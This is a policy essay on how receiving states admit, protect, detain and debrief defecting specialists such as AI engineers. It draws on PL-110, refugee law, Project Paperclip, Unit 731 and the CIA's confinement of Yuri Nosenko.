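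The waiver matters more than the speed because immigration law at the time excluded communists, and the agency's historians describe PL-110 as the main legal way around that bar. It could serve the same purpose today. American law still denies permanent residence to most people who belong to a communist party or left one recently, and the Chinese Communist Party has about 100 million members.

The waiver also covers much worse things than party membership. GAO's *Nazis And Axis Collaborators Were Used To Further U.S. Anti-Communist Objectives* (1985), a report by Congress's auditors, describes a man convicted in the 1930s of helping to plan the assassination of a senior East European official. The CIA brought him to the United States under an assumed name. About two years later, the immigration service discovered who he was and opened an investigation. The CIA then requested PL-110 status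 for him, disclosing the conviction and allegations of terrorism, and all three officials agreed in 1952.

A former SS officer in the same report entered on an ordinary visa. An intelligence officer went with him to the consulate and handed over a military background check that contained nothing damaging. In the early 1960s the agency learned that the man had helped confiscate Jewish property before the war, and GAO found no evidence that it acted on this. The ordinary visa route gave officials a reason to hide what they knew. PL-110 has few safeguards, but in the assassin's case it made officials put his record in writing and take responsibility for admitting him.

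PL-110 also leaves the specialist dependent on the agency's goodwill, because the status gives her no right to support that she can enforce in court.

### When punishment for revealing secrets is persecution

Asylum is the only route in the table that lets a specialist apply on her own behalf and challenge a refusal in court. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee must fear persecution for reasons of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. The persecution doesn't have to be probable, and in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987) the US Supreme Court suggested that a one-in-ten chance could be enough.

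A defector who claims refugee status may find it hard to show that she faces persecution for a reason that qualifies. Almost every state punishes people who give its secrets to a rival, and fair enforcement of such a law is not persecution. An engineer who sold her employer's code to pay a debt does not become a refugee because she would face a fair trial for theft. Her claim is stronger if her government would punish her for her opinions, or for opinions it wrongly thinks she holds.

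A 1997 case is close to an AI defector's situation. Fengchu Chang, chief engineer of a Chinese state-owned company, led a technical delegation to the United States and disobeyed orders to report any colleague who seemed likely to stay behind. The U.S. government argued that punishing him under China's state security law would be ordinary prosecution. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia disagreed, because Chang had defied the law for political reasons and China would punish him for doing so. One of the three judges, Samuel Alito, now on the Supreme Court, dissented in part.

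When German courts decide whether punishment amounts to persecution, they consider, among other things, whether the accused would get a harsher sentence than someone who did similar damage without a political motive. They call the extra punishment *Politmalus*, roughly a "political surcharge". European Union law likewise treats disproportionate or discriminatory punishment as a form of persecution. For an AI engineer, the comparison might start with how her home state treats staff who sell code to a domestic competitor. If they get three years and she would get life after a secret trial, the difference needs explaining.

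Evidence that officials have threatened a defector's relatives would probably do more to show persecution than the severity of the sentence she faces, because a fair prosecution doesn't require such threats. Chinese law allows life imprisonment for passing state secrets abroad, and death in the gravest cases, but American law also allows the death penalty for some espionage, so a severe sentence alone doesn't settle whether she faces persecution.

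A receiving state can also create the danger that it then has to assess. If a researcher comes to a conference with nothing to fear, intelligence officers persuade her to talk, and her government finds out, she may become a refugee because of that conversation. Officials hearing her claim should count that danger in full. The English Court of Appeal went further in *Danian* (1999) and held that even someone who had provoked his government in bad faith, to improve his claim, kept his protection if the risk was real.

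The same reasoning applies to an American engineer who takes secrets to Beijing. China joined the Refugee Convention in 1982, and its constitution allows the state to shelter foreigners who ask for asylum for political reasons. But American prosecutors charge people with stealing trade secrets whatever their politics, and defendants get a public trial with a defence lawyer. Unless the facts were unusual, the engineer would be a fugitive from prosecution and would not qualify as a refugee.

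### Protection for someone who loses an asylum case

A state that refuses asylum is still limited in where it may send the person. Article 33 of the Refugee Convention sets out the rule of non-refoulement, but exempts refugees who endanger the host country's security or whom a court has convicted of a particularly serious crime. Article 3 of the UN Convention against Torture has no exceptions. A state may not return anyone, even a spy or a murderer, to a country where there are substantial grounds for believing they would be in danger of torture, whether or not the torture would be politically motivated.

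European human rights law could protect a defecting engineer from being sent back even if a tribunal saw him as an ordinary thief facing prosecution rather than persecution. In *Liu v. Poland* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights barred Poland from extraditing a Taiwanese man whom China wanted for telephone fraud, a crime with no political element. The court found ill-treatment in Chinese detention so widespread that he did not need to show that he would be singled out. European states also may not send people to face execution.

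In 1946, before these treaties existed, American and Soviet commanders in Germany agreed informally that the United States would send back Soviet deserters and political exiles from its zone. According to the CIA history, the Army kept some defectors for questioning and returned others, depending on their rank and sometimes on the whims of the officer who received them.

Protection from return provides much less than asylum. It doesn't include a passport, a path to citizenship or a right to bring relatives, and it doesn't prevent removal to a safe third country. It may also not apply until the person arrives. The US Supreme Court held in *Sale v. Haitian Centers Council* (1993) that Article 33 did not bind American ships that turned back refugees at sea. The European court reached the opposite result under its own convention in *Hirsi Jamaa v. Italy* (2012). On the American view, the United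 States does not yet owe this protection to an engineer who speaks to its officials in another country, though that country has duties to her.

### Germany and Britain

Germany's closest equivalent to PL-110 is section 22 of its Residence Act. If the federal interior ministry declares that it wants to admit someone from abroad to protect Germany's political interests, the authorities must issue a residence permit, at first for up to three years. The law sets no annual limit and gives the intelligence services no formal role. The person has no practical way to force the ministry to issue a declaration. Germany has used this section for Afghans and for Russian opponents of the war in Ukraine, so a defector who entered under it would not stand out.

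In Britain, the home secretary can let someone stay even if they don't qualify under the published immigration rules. There is no public test or quota for defectors, so the decision can be quick. Anyone refused can ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful, and a special commission hears some national security cases with secret evidence. A well-known AI researcher might not need such permission, because Britain's Global Talent visa doesn't require a job offer.

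The American system is formally stricter, since three officials must agree and Congress has capped the numbers. Britain's flexibility suits an emergency, but it leaves the public unable to find out how often ministers use it or for whom.

### A visa for a whole class of specialists

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials worried that unpaid weapons scientists would work for whoever hired them. Congress responded by passing the *Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992*, which made 750 permanent-residence visas available to experts in nuclear, chemical, biological or other high-technology fields, not counting their spouses and children. The scientists did not need a job offer or an advanced degree, and the act did not require them to disclose what they knew.

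The Immigration and Naturalization Service (1995) issued its first rule for the programme in October 1995, three years after the act passed and a year before it expired. Applicants had to prove their expertise through two recognised experts or a US government official, according to a summary in the Meselson Archive. *Soviet Scientist Visa Category to Expire This Month* (1996) reported that, as the deadline approached, the service told its offices to decide every pending case because it would deny any petition still open after that date. About 300 of the 750 visas went unused.

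Congress revived the act in September 2002 for another four years and raised the limit to 950. The rule in the Department of Homeland Security's *Classification of Certain Scientists of the Commonwealth of Independent States* (2005) again came late, taking effect in May 2005, 16 months before the act was due to expire. It replaced the applicants' own paperwork, which had been hard to obtain and judge, with a letter from the State Department's nonproliferation bureau. The bureau had worked with many of these scientists for years.

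A similar visa for AI specialists would have advantages over PL-110. Entering through a public programme would not reveal whether someone had given away secrets, so her relatives at home might be a little safer. Officials could also protect her before they knew whether she would talk. But the State Department has no comparable relationship with engineers at closed Chinese laboratories, so it would struggle to verify what they had worked on. China might also react differently from Russia, which in 1992 was a weakened state that accepted American help in employing its scientists. Beijing would see a visa for its AI engineers as an open attempt to strip its laboratories of staff, and could respond by stopping more of them from travelling.

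### What Project Paperclip promised and hid

Some of the most knowledgeable specialists have helped to do terrible things. In July 1945 the American military approved a project to bring in German scientists, first called Overcast and later Paperclip. According to GAO, officials first authorised 350 recruits, then 1,000, and by April 1951 they had recruited 528, of whom 459 had immigrated. Larger totals also count later programmes and relatives. The National Archives' *Records of the Secretary of Defense (RG 330)* hold more than 1,500 personal files from Paperclip and similar projects.

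Official policy excluded war criminals and active Nazis. Joining the Nazi party before 1933 or holding any leadership position in it counted as evidence against a candidate. Most recruits turned out to have belonged to the party or its affiliates. Captain Bosquet Wev, the navy officer who ran the programme, thought this no longer mattered. *Post-World War II Recruitment of German Scientists* (1995), a staff memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, quotes him complaining in 1948 that dwelling on Nazi ties was "beating a dead Nazi horse". He warned that delay could drive the scientists to the Russians.

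Some officials forged dossiers and suppressed evidence to get recruits past the rules, according to The Scientist's *In The Name Of Scientific Gain, We Whitewashed Nazi Scientists*. The FBI could not make up for this if it didn't know whom to check. As late as December 1947, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had to advise that the bureau should receive the scientists' names, in *German Specialists and Scientists in the United States Under the Protective Custody*.

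Arthur Rudolph's case shows how long the consequences of granting entry can take to emerge. He directed production of the V-2 rocket at Mittelwerk, an underground factory that used prisoners from the Dora concentration camp, where about 20,000 people died. According to JTA's *Three German Rocket Engineers Said to Have Worked with an Accused Nazi*, he had joined the Nazi party in 1931, early enough to count against him under Paperclip's rules. In 1947 he told American investigators that he had attended a hanging of prisoners accused of sabotage, J. Weekly reported. The United States let him stay, and he later managed the Saturn V rocket program, which took astronauts to the moon.

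The Justice Department questioned him again in 1982 and 1983. He admitted that he had asked for slave labourers and knew they were dying of maltreatment, according to transcripts described in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985). He signed an agreement to leave the United States and give up his US citizenship, and the department agreed not to prosecute. He left for Hamburg in March 1984 and kept his government pension. West Germany later restored his German citizenship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Was NASA Rocket Expert Before Leaving U.S.*

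Rudolph's supporters said the government had treated him unfairly. One wrote, in a letter held by the Reagan Library (2023), that officials had coerced him into leaving and then broken the agreement by falsely accusing him of working thousands of labourers to death. Rudolph sued to cancel the agreement. The judge dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction but cited a Canadian court's finding that Rudolph had called for and directed forced labour, according to JTA's *Court Dismisses Suit by an Ex-Nazi to Invalidate Accord to Leave U.S*.

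Arthur Rudolph's complaint of coercion is weak, since he had a lawyer and could have fought the case in court. The US government's conduct is harder to excuse, because it knew a good deal in 1947 but acted only 36 years later, when it no longer needed his rockets. The delay was bad for the survivors of Dora and for specialists' trust in what officials tell them.

### Immunity for Unit 731

Unit 731 was the Japanese army's biological weapons unit in occupied China. Its doctors infected prisoners with plague and other diseases and cut some of them open alive. They killed at least 3,000 people in experiments, by the usual estimate, and many more in attacks on Chinese towns. American investigators wanted the results, and in May 1947 General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation of Japan, asked Washington to approve immunity for the unit's scientists, according to the Chinese state newspaper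 China Daily, which cites American records. The unit's leaders, including General Shiro Ishii, handed over their data and escaped prosecution. Most stayed in Japan, so the deal gave them immunity rather than entry to the United States.

China Daily's *Devil's deal stole justice from dead* quotes an American report from that summer, which held that the data's importance to national security would "far outweigh" the value of war crimes trials. Supporters of the deal could add that no ethical scientist would ever repeat the experiments, that the results might help doctors protect people from a biological attack, and that the Soviet Union was trying to question the same men. If such a deal prevents an epidemic, refusing it would also harm people.

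This argument depends on whether the data saved anyone, and it is hard to name a vaccine or treatment that needed it. The data came from one weapons programme and went to another. The argument for Paperclip is stronger because the rockets worked, though nobody can say how many lives they saved or whether the Soviet Union would have gained much from the men America took.

Most of the dead were Chinese, and their families had a claim to justice that Washington had no right to trade away, however useful the data was. Santa Clara University's *Post-War Cover-Up and Legacy* quotes the historian Sheldon Harris's judgement that the cover-up denied victims "the justice they deserved". The deal also required secrecy, so relatives could not learn what had happened. The Soviet Union tried twelve members of the unit in December 1949, and a book held by the University of Virginia School of Law documents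 the proceedings. American officials dismissed the trial as propaganda, though they had reason to know that much of it was true.

Granting immunity in exchange for records also creates a practical problem, because the prospect of such a deal gives a scientist a reason to keep careful records of an atrocity but no reason to stop it.

A state can often get a specialist's knowledge without promising full immunity. American prosecutors sometimes agree not to use a person's own statements against them but stay free to bring charges based on other evidence. Some specialists would refuse to talk on those terms, and the state would lose what they know. That loss may be worth accepting when the crime is mass killing, but it is harder to accept if the specialist can help stop ongoing abuses.

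### An engineer who built a surveillance system

Another hypothetical engineer spent six years building software that a rival state uses to watch its population. He asks for asylum and offers to explain how the system works.

Article 1F of the Refugee Convention excludes people from refugee status if there are serious reasons for considering that they have committed a war crime, a crime against humanity, a serious non-political crime outside the country of refuge, or acts contrary to the purposes of the United Nations. Surveillance is not on this list, so to exclude a defector who worked on it, officials would have to connect his work to a listed crime, such as the persecution or unlawful imprisonment of civilians as part of a widespread or systematic attack. In Xinjiang, police used software to pick out people for investigation, and the UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's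 detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims there may amount to crimes against humanity.

The case then depends on what the engineer himself did and knew. In *JS (Sri Lanka)* (2010) the UK Supreme Court held that a person can be excluded only if he knowingly made a voluntary and significant contribution to an organisation's crimes, and that membership alone is not enough. If the engineer wrote a general program for searching video, and the police later used it against a minority without telling him, he should keep his claim. If he tuned the system to flag people by ethnicity and saw lists of the people the police then detained, officials should probably exclude him, though they would also have to consider whether he could safely have refused.

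Excluding a defector doesn't let the state send him home, because the ban on return to torture still protects him. PL-110 could even give him permanent residence, since it overrides American immigration law. But PL-110 would not cancel the duty under the Convention against Torture to extradite anyone suspected of torture or complicity in it, or refer them to prosecutors.

Germany has tried a defector for his earlier crimes. Anwar Raslan, a Syrian intelligence colonel, defected in 2012 and found refuge in Germany two years later. In 2015 he told the Berlin police that he feared Syrian agents were following him, and he described his career to them. In 2022 a court in Koblenz convicted him of crimes against humanity, partly on the basis of what he had told German officials, and sentenced him to life in prison. Intelligence agencies may worry that the verdict will discourage other defectors.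 For the people tortured in his prison, it was the first time any court had convicted a senior Syrian government official for what was done to them.

The argument from saved lives is stronger for the surveillance engineer than it was for Ishii, because the engineer's knowledge could help the people the system harms. He might explain how to avoid it, identify the foreign companies that supply its parts, or give evidence against those who ordered the arrests. Officials could admit him for these purposes while keeping his record on file and promising no immunity. The argument would be far weaker if the receiving state wanted him to build the same system for its own police.

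### Three of the hundred places

The hypothetical engineer from the earlier sections built computing clusters, and nothing suggests that she took part in abuses. Copying her employer's training code may well be a crime, but it is unlikely to be serious enough to exclude her from refugee status under Article 1F. Her immediate problem is that she is at a conference in a third country. If the receiving state is the United States, she can't apply for asylum from there, and her employer would notice she was missing before she could get a work visa.

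American officials could parole her, her husband and their child within days, and ask for PL-110 status once they had arrived. The family would use three of the year's 100 places. If every specialist brought a partner and one child, the places would cover 33 families a year.

It's less clear whether the engineer's parents and brother qualify, because Section 3508 doesn't define "immediate family". If officials read the term generously and found a way to get all three relatives out, her case would use six places instead of three. In a busy year, this would give the agency a reason to prefer single specialists or to leave behind the relatives most at risk. Congress could remove that incentive by counting only the specialist, as it did for the Soviet scientists.

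She should also apply for asylum soon after she lands, even if officials tell her she won't need it. Applicants normally have a year to apply, and her husband could make his own claim, since her defection may have put him in danger. If one of the three officials then refused to sign, a judge would still have to hear the family's asylum claims.

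## Custody and the specialist's freedom to leave

A specialist who has just reached the receiving state usually has little money, no friends nearby and good reason to fear her home state's agents, so she will probably accept if officers offer her a guarded house. This is retention by agreement as long as she is free to change her mind. It becomes retention by dependence when nobody would stop her from leaving but she has no practical way to leave, because the agency holds her passport, pays her allowance and can ask for her parole to end. It is retention by detention if a guard would stop her from leaving.

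Officers can end up detaining a specialist who agreed to stay, without ever deciding to detain her. They might take her phone in the first week because her home state could trace it. In the third week she asks to visit an old classmate, and they tell her it isn't safe yet. By the third month she has stopped asking. The form she signed on arrival is then poor evidence that she still agrees to stay. A better test is whether the officers would let her leave if she asked.

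### Why the CIA suspected Yuri Nosenko

Nosenko first approached the CIA in Geneva in June 1962, while he was guarding a Soviet delegation for the KGB. Tennent Bagley, the officer who questioned him, cabled Washington that Nosenko had "conclusively proved his bona fides". Bagley changed his mind within days, after reading what Anatoliy Golitsyn, an earlier KGB defector, had told the agency.

John Hart, a retired CIA officer, studied the Nosenko case for six months in 1976 and presented the agency's view to the House Select Committee on Assassinations in 1978. In *Testimony of John Hart*, he blamed the suspicion of Nosenko on Golitsyn, whom a psychiatrist and a psychologist had separately diagnosed as paranoid. Golitsyn believed that the KGB was running a vast deception against the West and would send false defectors to discredit him. The CIA let him study Nosenko's tapes and suggest questions.

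In *Prepared Testimony of Mr. Tennent H. Bagley* (1978), Bagley replied that Golitsyn's theories had not caused his doubts about Nosenko. He said he had found at least a dozen points where Nosenko's information overlapped with Golitsyn's, and that Nosenko's version tended to lead investigators away from possible spies, including one inside the CIA.

Some of the evidence against Nosenko came from CIA mistakes. He said he was drunk at every Geneva meeting, and the "transcripts" were based on notes by an officer who spoke little Russian. They recorded him as claiming to have graduated from the Soviet Union's leading military academy, when he had mentioned a naval preparatory school. Another defector who worked for the agency later counted about 150 discrepancies between the transcripts and the tapes, but Hart found no sign that anyone asked him for a full report.

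Nosenko came back to Geneva in January 1964, determined not to return to Moscow. Bagley promised him $50,000, a contract worth $25,000 a year and at least $10,000 more for exposing a Soviet spy in a Western government. By then Bagley and his superiors thought Nosenko was probably a plant, and they hid their suspicion so that he couldn't warn the KGB. Nosenko therefore agreed to come without knowing that the CIA's welcome was insincere. He also said that he had reviewed the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's accused assassin, and that the KGB had never questioned Oswald, a claim that could have enormous consequences if he was lying.

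From 12 February he lived in a CIA house near Washington, under constant guard but on friendly terms. He worried that the agency would take his information and then discard him, and he began drinking heavily. Bagley recalled that he was usually sober when he dodged questions.

### How the confinement began and ended

On 2 April 1964 Richard Helms, then head of the CIA's clandestine operations, discussed Nosenko with Nicholas Katzenbach, the deputy attorney general. As Hart remembered the reasoning, Nosenko could be confined because he was in the country on parole, a quick way to admit defectors, and so was not legally within the United States in the normal sense. The next day the agency's general counsel advised that the confinement was proper, according to a CIA summary of the file. Hart did not believe that the Justice Department knew what conditions the agency planned, and nobody then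 expected to hold Nosenko for years.

On 4 April officers gave him a polygraph test. To frighten him, they also attached a fake device that they said would read his brainwaves. The examiner had instructions to tell him he had failed. Guards then pretended to arrest him and made him strip and put on prison clothes.

The planners copied the treatment that Frederick Barghoorn, an American professor, had received in a Moscow prison the year before. They put Nosenko in a top-floor room in Clinton, Maryland, and blocked the window. He had to get up at six and could not lie down until ten at night. For long periods he had nothing to read, and the guards watched television through earphones so that he wouldn't hear it. When he made a chess set from threads of his clothing, they took it away. He made calendars out of lint to keep track of the date, but lost them each time he had to sweep the room.

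In August 1965 the CIA moved him to a windowless concrete building in Virginia, constructed to hold him. Hart estimated that the cell was 10 to 12 feet square and compared it to a bank vault. The agency held him for 1,277 days and questioned him on 292 of them. At one point he seemed to hallucinate. A medical officer decided he was pretending, but Hart thought the isolation might have caused real hallucinations.

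Helms, by then director of the CIA, lost patience in August 1966 and gave the officers 60 days to finish. They asked to question Nosenko under sodium amytal, a sedative they hoped would weaken his defences, but Helms refused. Instead, they gave him another series of polygraph tests that October, in which he spent more than 28 hours on the machine. They left him strapped to the chair during breaks, one of which lasted four hours.

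Bagley also wrote private notes on ways to end the case, including "Liquidate the man" and committing him to a mental hospital. Bagley later said that he didn't remember the notes, that he had probably jotted down every conceivable option, and that nobody had ever proposed such measures.

In 1967 Helms gave the case to his deputy, Admiral Rufus Taylor, who brought in the CIA's Office of Security. The agency moved Nosenko back to the Washington area that October and gradually gave him more freedom. A year later both the Office of Security and the FBI concluded that he was a genuine defector. He became a paid consultant in March 1969, gained full freedom that April and took American citizenship in 1974. The CIA later honoured many of the promises Bagley had made in Geneva.

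### Who approved it and who objected

Hart and Bagley disagree about whether the Office of Security objected to Nosenko's treatment. Hart told the House Select Committee on Assassinations that the office had refused some of the harsher plans, including one to give Nosenko only a slop pail for a toilet. Bagley said that nobody from the office had ever complained about the treatment. The file summary attributes the conditions of confinement to the office, which ran the prison even though it may have softened the regime.

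Howard Osborn, the office's director from July 1964, in 1973 listed Nosenko's "jail" among activities that, in his opinion, conflicted with the law that had created the CIA. He wrote that senior officials had approved these activities except where he noted otherwise (Osborn (1973), in *Family Jewels*). In 1974 William Colby, then director of the CIA, told the Justice Department that the confinement might count as kidnapping.

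The FBI at first accepted Nosenko as genuine, but it had no direct access to him for five years from 3 April 1964. Leonard McCoy, an officer in the CIA's Soviet division, warned in April 1966 that the case was harming intelligence collection on the Soviet Union.

Hart gave the agency's handling the lowest mark the committee would allow and called the case "an abomination". In his 1976 CIA study, however, he concluded that Helms and other senior officials were not responsible for the errors, because subordinates had given them incomplete and misleading reports. This is hard to accept in full, because Helms had sought the legal approval himself and knew how long Nosenko had been in solitary confinement, and senior officers had inspected the Virginia building before it opened.

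Bagley gave six reasons for the detention. Nosenko had resisted serious questioning while he was free, and his behaviour threatened to embarrass the agency. The evidence suggested that he was a plant, which could mean that Oswald had worked for the KGB or that Soviet spies were inside the American government. If officers had confronted him while he was free, he could have avoided them indefinitely. The Warren Commission, which was investigating Kennedy's murder, had little time.

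Bagley also defended the conditions. He said the blocked windows kept Nosenko from contacting anyone, a doctor approved the diet, and each day of questioning required days of checking and preparation. He said a new building was cheaper than renting a house and paying a larger guard force.

Several of these reasons could justify a few weeks of close questioning, but none explains three and a half years of detention. According to the file summary, the Office of Security's records contain a reason for the original confinement but none for continuing it so long. Even if Bagley was right that Nosenko was a plant, the detention produced no confession and exposed no Soviet spy in Washington. Committee member Harold Sawyer suggested to Hart that the agency could simply have declined to believe Nosenko. Bagley conceded in hindsight that books, better food and informal conversation would probably have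 worked as well.

The dispute over Nosenko's honesty never fully ended. John Schindler, a former counterintelligence official, told The Washington Times (2023) that Golitsyn had become a "fantasist" but that Nosenko had also lied. According to the Los Angeles Times' *KGB agent defected, then was imprisoned three years by the U.S*, Bagley was still arguing in 2007 that Nosenko was false. CIA officials brought Nosenko a flag and a letter of thanks shortly before he died in 2008. He had said he held no grudge.

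### Damage to the agency's other work

The suspicion spread well beyond Nosenko. Intelligence officers normally trust a report more when an independent source confirms it, but according to the 1976 study, officers who believed in a grand Soviet deception treated confirmation as further evidence of it.

Nosenko suggested that the CIA recruit two old friends of his: Vladimir Suslov, a senior UN official in New York, and Vasiliy Vakhrushev, a Soviet diplomat in Paris. Other reports suggested that both men might be open to an approach. Bagley took this agreement as a sign that the KGB was offering them as bait. The division made some attempts to pursue them, though it is unclear from the study how serious these were.

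In 1968 the CIA's inspector general criticised the Soviet division as too pessimistic and blamed its preoccupation with Nosenko. Several senior officers told Hart's team that the theory had set back work against the Soviet Union by years. That estimate is only a judgement, because the team had no time to examine most of the case files.

The study also found that almost all of the CIA's human sources on Soviet strategy between 1949 and 1970 had volunteered. An agency that relies on volunteers has both a practical and a moral reason not to be known for imprisoning them. The same presumably applies to AI specialists, because an agency could approach few of them inside a closed laboratory.

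### Farm Hall, Yurchenko and Amiri

British officers learned a great deal at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, without threatening anyone. They held ten German nuclear scientists there from July 1945 to January 1946, including Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn. The scientists had good food, newspapers and a piano, and they talked freely because they didn't know that hidden microphones were recording them. On 6 August they heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe it, and his early estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed were far too high. The Allies learned from these conversations how far Germany had been from building a bomb.

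Allied troops had captured the Germans, so they were not defectors. They lived comfortably, but Britain held them without charge, and they worried about their families, who didn't know where the men were. Britain's use of hidden microphones is also a poor model for handling defectors, since a defector who finds one in her bedroom is unlikely to trust her hosts again.

Vitaly Yurchenko's case shows that an agency can lose a source through neglect as well as cruelty. Yurchenko, a senior KGB officer, defected in Rome in August 1985. Within hours of arriving in Virginia, he gave his questioners enough detail to start hunting for two Soviet spies in American intelligence, according to Washingtonian's *The Amazing Story of the Russian Defector Who Changed His Mind* (2018). The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Reportedly Ignored Yurchenko Depression* described his disastrous meeting with a woman he loved,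 the wife of a Soviet diplomat in Canada. The newspaper's anonymous sources said the CIA had at times left him with junior officers and guards who spoke no Russian.

At a Washington restaurant on 2 November, he told his guard that he was leaving and that it would not be the guard's fault if he didn't come back. According to *The Double Defector*, a blog history of the case, he then walked to the Soviet embassy. Two days later he held a press conference there and accused the Americans of drugging and abducting him. State Department officials met him to check that he was leaving of his own free will, and he flew home.

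Time's *The Spy Who Returned to the Cold* reported that many CIA officials thought his handlers had failed to form a strong bond with him. Few believed he had taken any American secrets beyond knowledge of how the CIA questions defectors. That loss was real but limited, and the guard was right not to stop him. The CIA afterwards assigned more experienced officers to defectors, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US vacuum in handling Soviet defectors*. This was a better remedy than confining defectors.

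Iran executed the nuclear scientist Shahram Amiri in August 2016, just over six years after he returned from the United States. He had disappeared on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia in 2009, leaving his wife and young son in Iran. In one video that appeared in June 2010, he said that American agents had kidnapped and tortured him. In another that month, he said that he was free and studying. In July he went to the office in Washington that handles Iran's affairs and asked to go home. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, said that he had been free to come and was free to go. Iranian officials welcomed him at the airport in Tehran, where his son was waiting, but later imprisoned him.

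The United States would have been wrong to hold Amiri to save his life, because the same argument would justify holding any defector with a vengeful government. But officials had a duty to make sure that he understood the danger and could discuss threats to his son with someone outside the CIA. They also had a duty to keep quiet after he left. Instead, anonymous American officials told reporters that he had informed for the CIA from inside Iran and that the agency had set aside $5 million for him. Nobody can show that those remarks caused his death, since Tehran already had reason to suspect him, but they made it much harder for him to claim that he had been a victim.

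### What the law allows now

Article 9 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary detention. The state must tell people why it is arresting them, and anyone it detains may ask a court to rule without delay on whether the detention is lawful. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2014 that detention on security grounds, without a plan to prosecute, is justified only against a present, direct and imperative threat that milder measures can't address. Knowing valuable secrets is not such a threat. The United States ratified the covenant in 1992 but declared that its courts could not apply it directly, and China has not ratified it.

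Both countries are parties to the Convention against Torture, which prohibits torture even in war or emergency and also requires states to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. The UN's prison standards, the Nelson Mandela Rules, are not binding but are a useful benchmark. They prohibit solitary confinement for more than 15 consecutive days, and Nosenko's confinement lasted 85 times that long.

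The CIA could not easily repeat the parole argument of 1964. American immigration law still treats parolees as if they had not entered the country, but in *Clark v. Martinez* (2005) the Supreme Court held that the government may generally hold even parolees for only about six months after a deportation order if it has no realistic prospect of deporting them. The power to detain them belongs to the immigration authorities, and the National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA police powers. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also protects foreigners on American soil.

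Congress has also restricted interrogation. The Detainee Treatment Act of 2005 bans cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody anywhere in the world. A 2015 law limits most interrogators to the techniques in a published Army manual, though a government lawyer might argue that the law covers only people held in armed conflicts.

One remaining lawful way to detain a specialist is to arrest her as a material witness, which a judge can order if her testimony is needed in a criminal case. Prosecutors might seek such an order for a specialist who knows about chip smuggling, but she would have a lawyer and a hearing.

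In *De Wilde, Ooms and Versyp v. Belgium* (1971), the European Court of Human Rights held that three homeless men who had turned themselves in to the police had not thereby given up their right to have a judge review their detention. By the same reasoning, a defector who agrees to live in a guarded house does not give up her right to leave it.

An American engineer who defected to China would have weaker protection. In national security cases, Chinese police can hold a suspect for up to six months outside the ordinary detention system and restrict access to a lawyer. Officials can also stop foreigners from leaving the country. If they came to doubt the engineer's account, they could lawfully confine the engineer to the guarded house.

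### Rules for a guarded house

Consent should be in writing, in the specialist's own language, and she should be able to withdraw it. The document should say where she will live, who holds her passport and what happens if she stops cooperating. It would be safer for her own lawyer to hold the passport. If she withdraws consent, she must still be protected from being sent back and have enough money to live on, or the right to withdraw means little.

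Freedom to leave creates a security risk, because a false defector could leave as soon as the questions became difficult, as Bagley feared, and report what the agency had asked. The agency can reduce the damage by letting her meet few of its staff, keeping her away from secret premises, and holding back its most revealing questions until it has checked her early answers.

Protective custody also needs a time limit. A specialist might agree to 30 days in a guarded house and then decide, away from her questioners, whether to renew. If a specific threat made it necessary to hold her against her will, such as foreign agents finding the house, officials with the legal power to do so might have 72 hours to convince a judge that it was justified. Checking an account of a secret data centre could take much longer, so the agency would often have to release someone it still doubted. It could refuse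 her access to secrets and, where the law allowed, watch her, but surveillance takes many officers and she might still get a message out.

The specialist should have a lawyer and a doctor who do not answer to the agency. Nosenko had a right to go to court but no telephone and nobody to act for him. The doctors who checked his diet and dismissed his hallucinations worked for the people holding him. Hart later urged the CIA in his study to keep doctors and lawyers out of work that was not properly theirs.

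Each outsider adds some risk of a leak. If ten people know where a defector is and each has, for illustration, a 1 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 percent. Two more people raise it to about 11.4 percent. The lawyer may also advise her to say nothing. But an independent doctor's records would have helped the United States answer Yurchenko's claim that the CIA had drugged him.

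Outside review matters because an agency's leaders may not learn what is happening in their own safe house. Hart found that reports to Helms had described the treatment of Nosenko in the mildest possible words. A judge or inspector should see the original recordings and speak to the specialist alone, at fixed intervals and whenever she asks. These reviews take time from an urgent investigation, and a reviewer could order the release of a real spy. Courts accept a similar risk with ordinary suspects, and an agency with good evidence should be able to persuade a judge who has the right security clearance.

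### A message from home

The hypothetical engineer from the earlier sections has been in a guarded house in Virginia for six weeks. Her brother says in a message that the police have questioned him twice and that everything will be fine if she comes home. She tells the officers she wants to leave the next day.

Officials may ask her to wait and explain why, and should tell her plainly what happened to Amiri. Her lawyer and an independent doctor should see her without the officers present, partly to find out whether anyone has threatened her. The agency could offer her a safe way to call her brother, though a call may put him at greater risk. If she still wants to go, officials should give back her passport, let her leave, and say nothing in public about what she told them.

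Her husband can decide for himself and may want to stay with their child. The agency should not settle any disagreement between them, and it must not use the child to keep her there. If the parents can't agree, a family court should decide, in private, before either parent takes the child abroad.

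## Conducting the debriefing and limiting what is asked

A specialist who stays and agrees to talk may answer questions for months. Her questioners need an accurate account from someone who is frightened and depends on them. They also have to avoid asking about some of what she knows, because a willing source can hand over things that the receiving state has no good reason to take.

The most detailed international standard for this work is the Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering* (2021). They are usually known as the Méndez Principles, after Juan Méndez, a former UN special rapporteur on torture who co-chaired the committee that wrote them. They expressly cover intelligence debriefings, but they are not a treaty, so no court enforces them directly. The United Nations has based a manual for its own police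 on them.

### From consent to correction

Before the first session, the lead officer should tell the specialist how the agency will record her, who will be in the room, who will read the record and what they may use it for. Under the Méndez Principles, interviewers write a plan that names everyone present and need the person's free and informed consent to the method of recording.

A defector's consent should also specify how the agency may use what she tells it. She might agree to help the government judge a threat but refuse to help its companies. If she changes her mind later, the agency can stop sending the record to new readers, though the officers who debriefed her will still know what she said.

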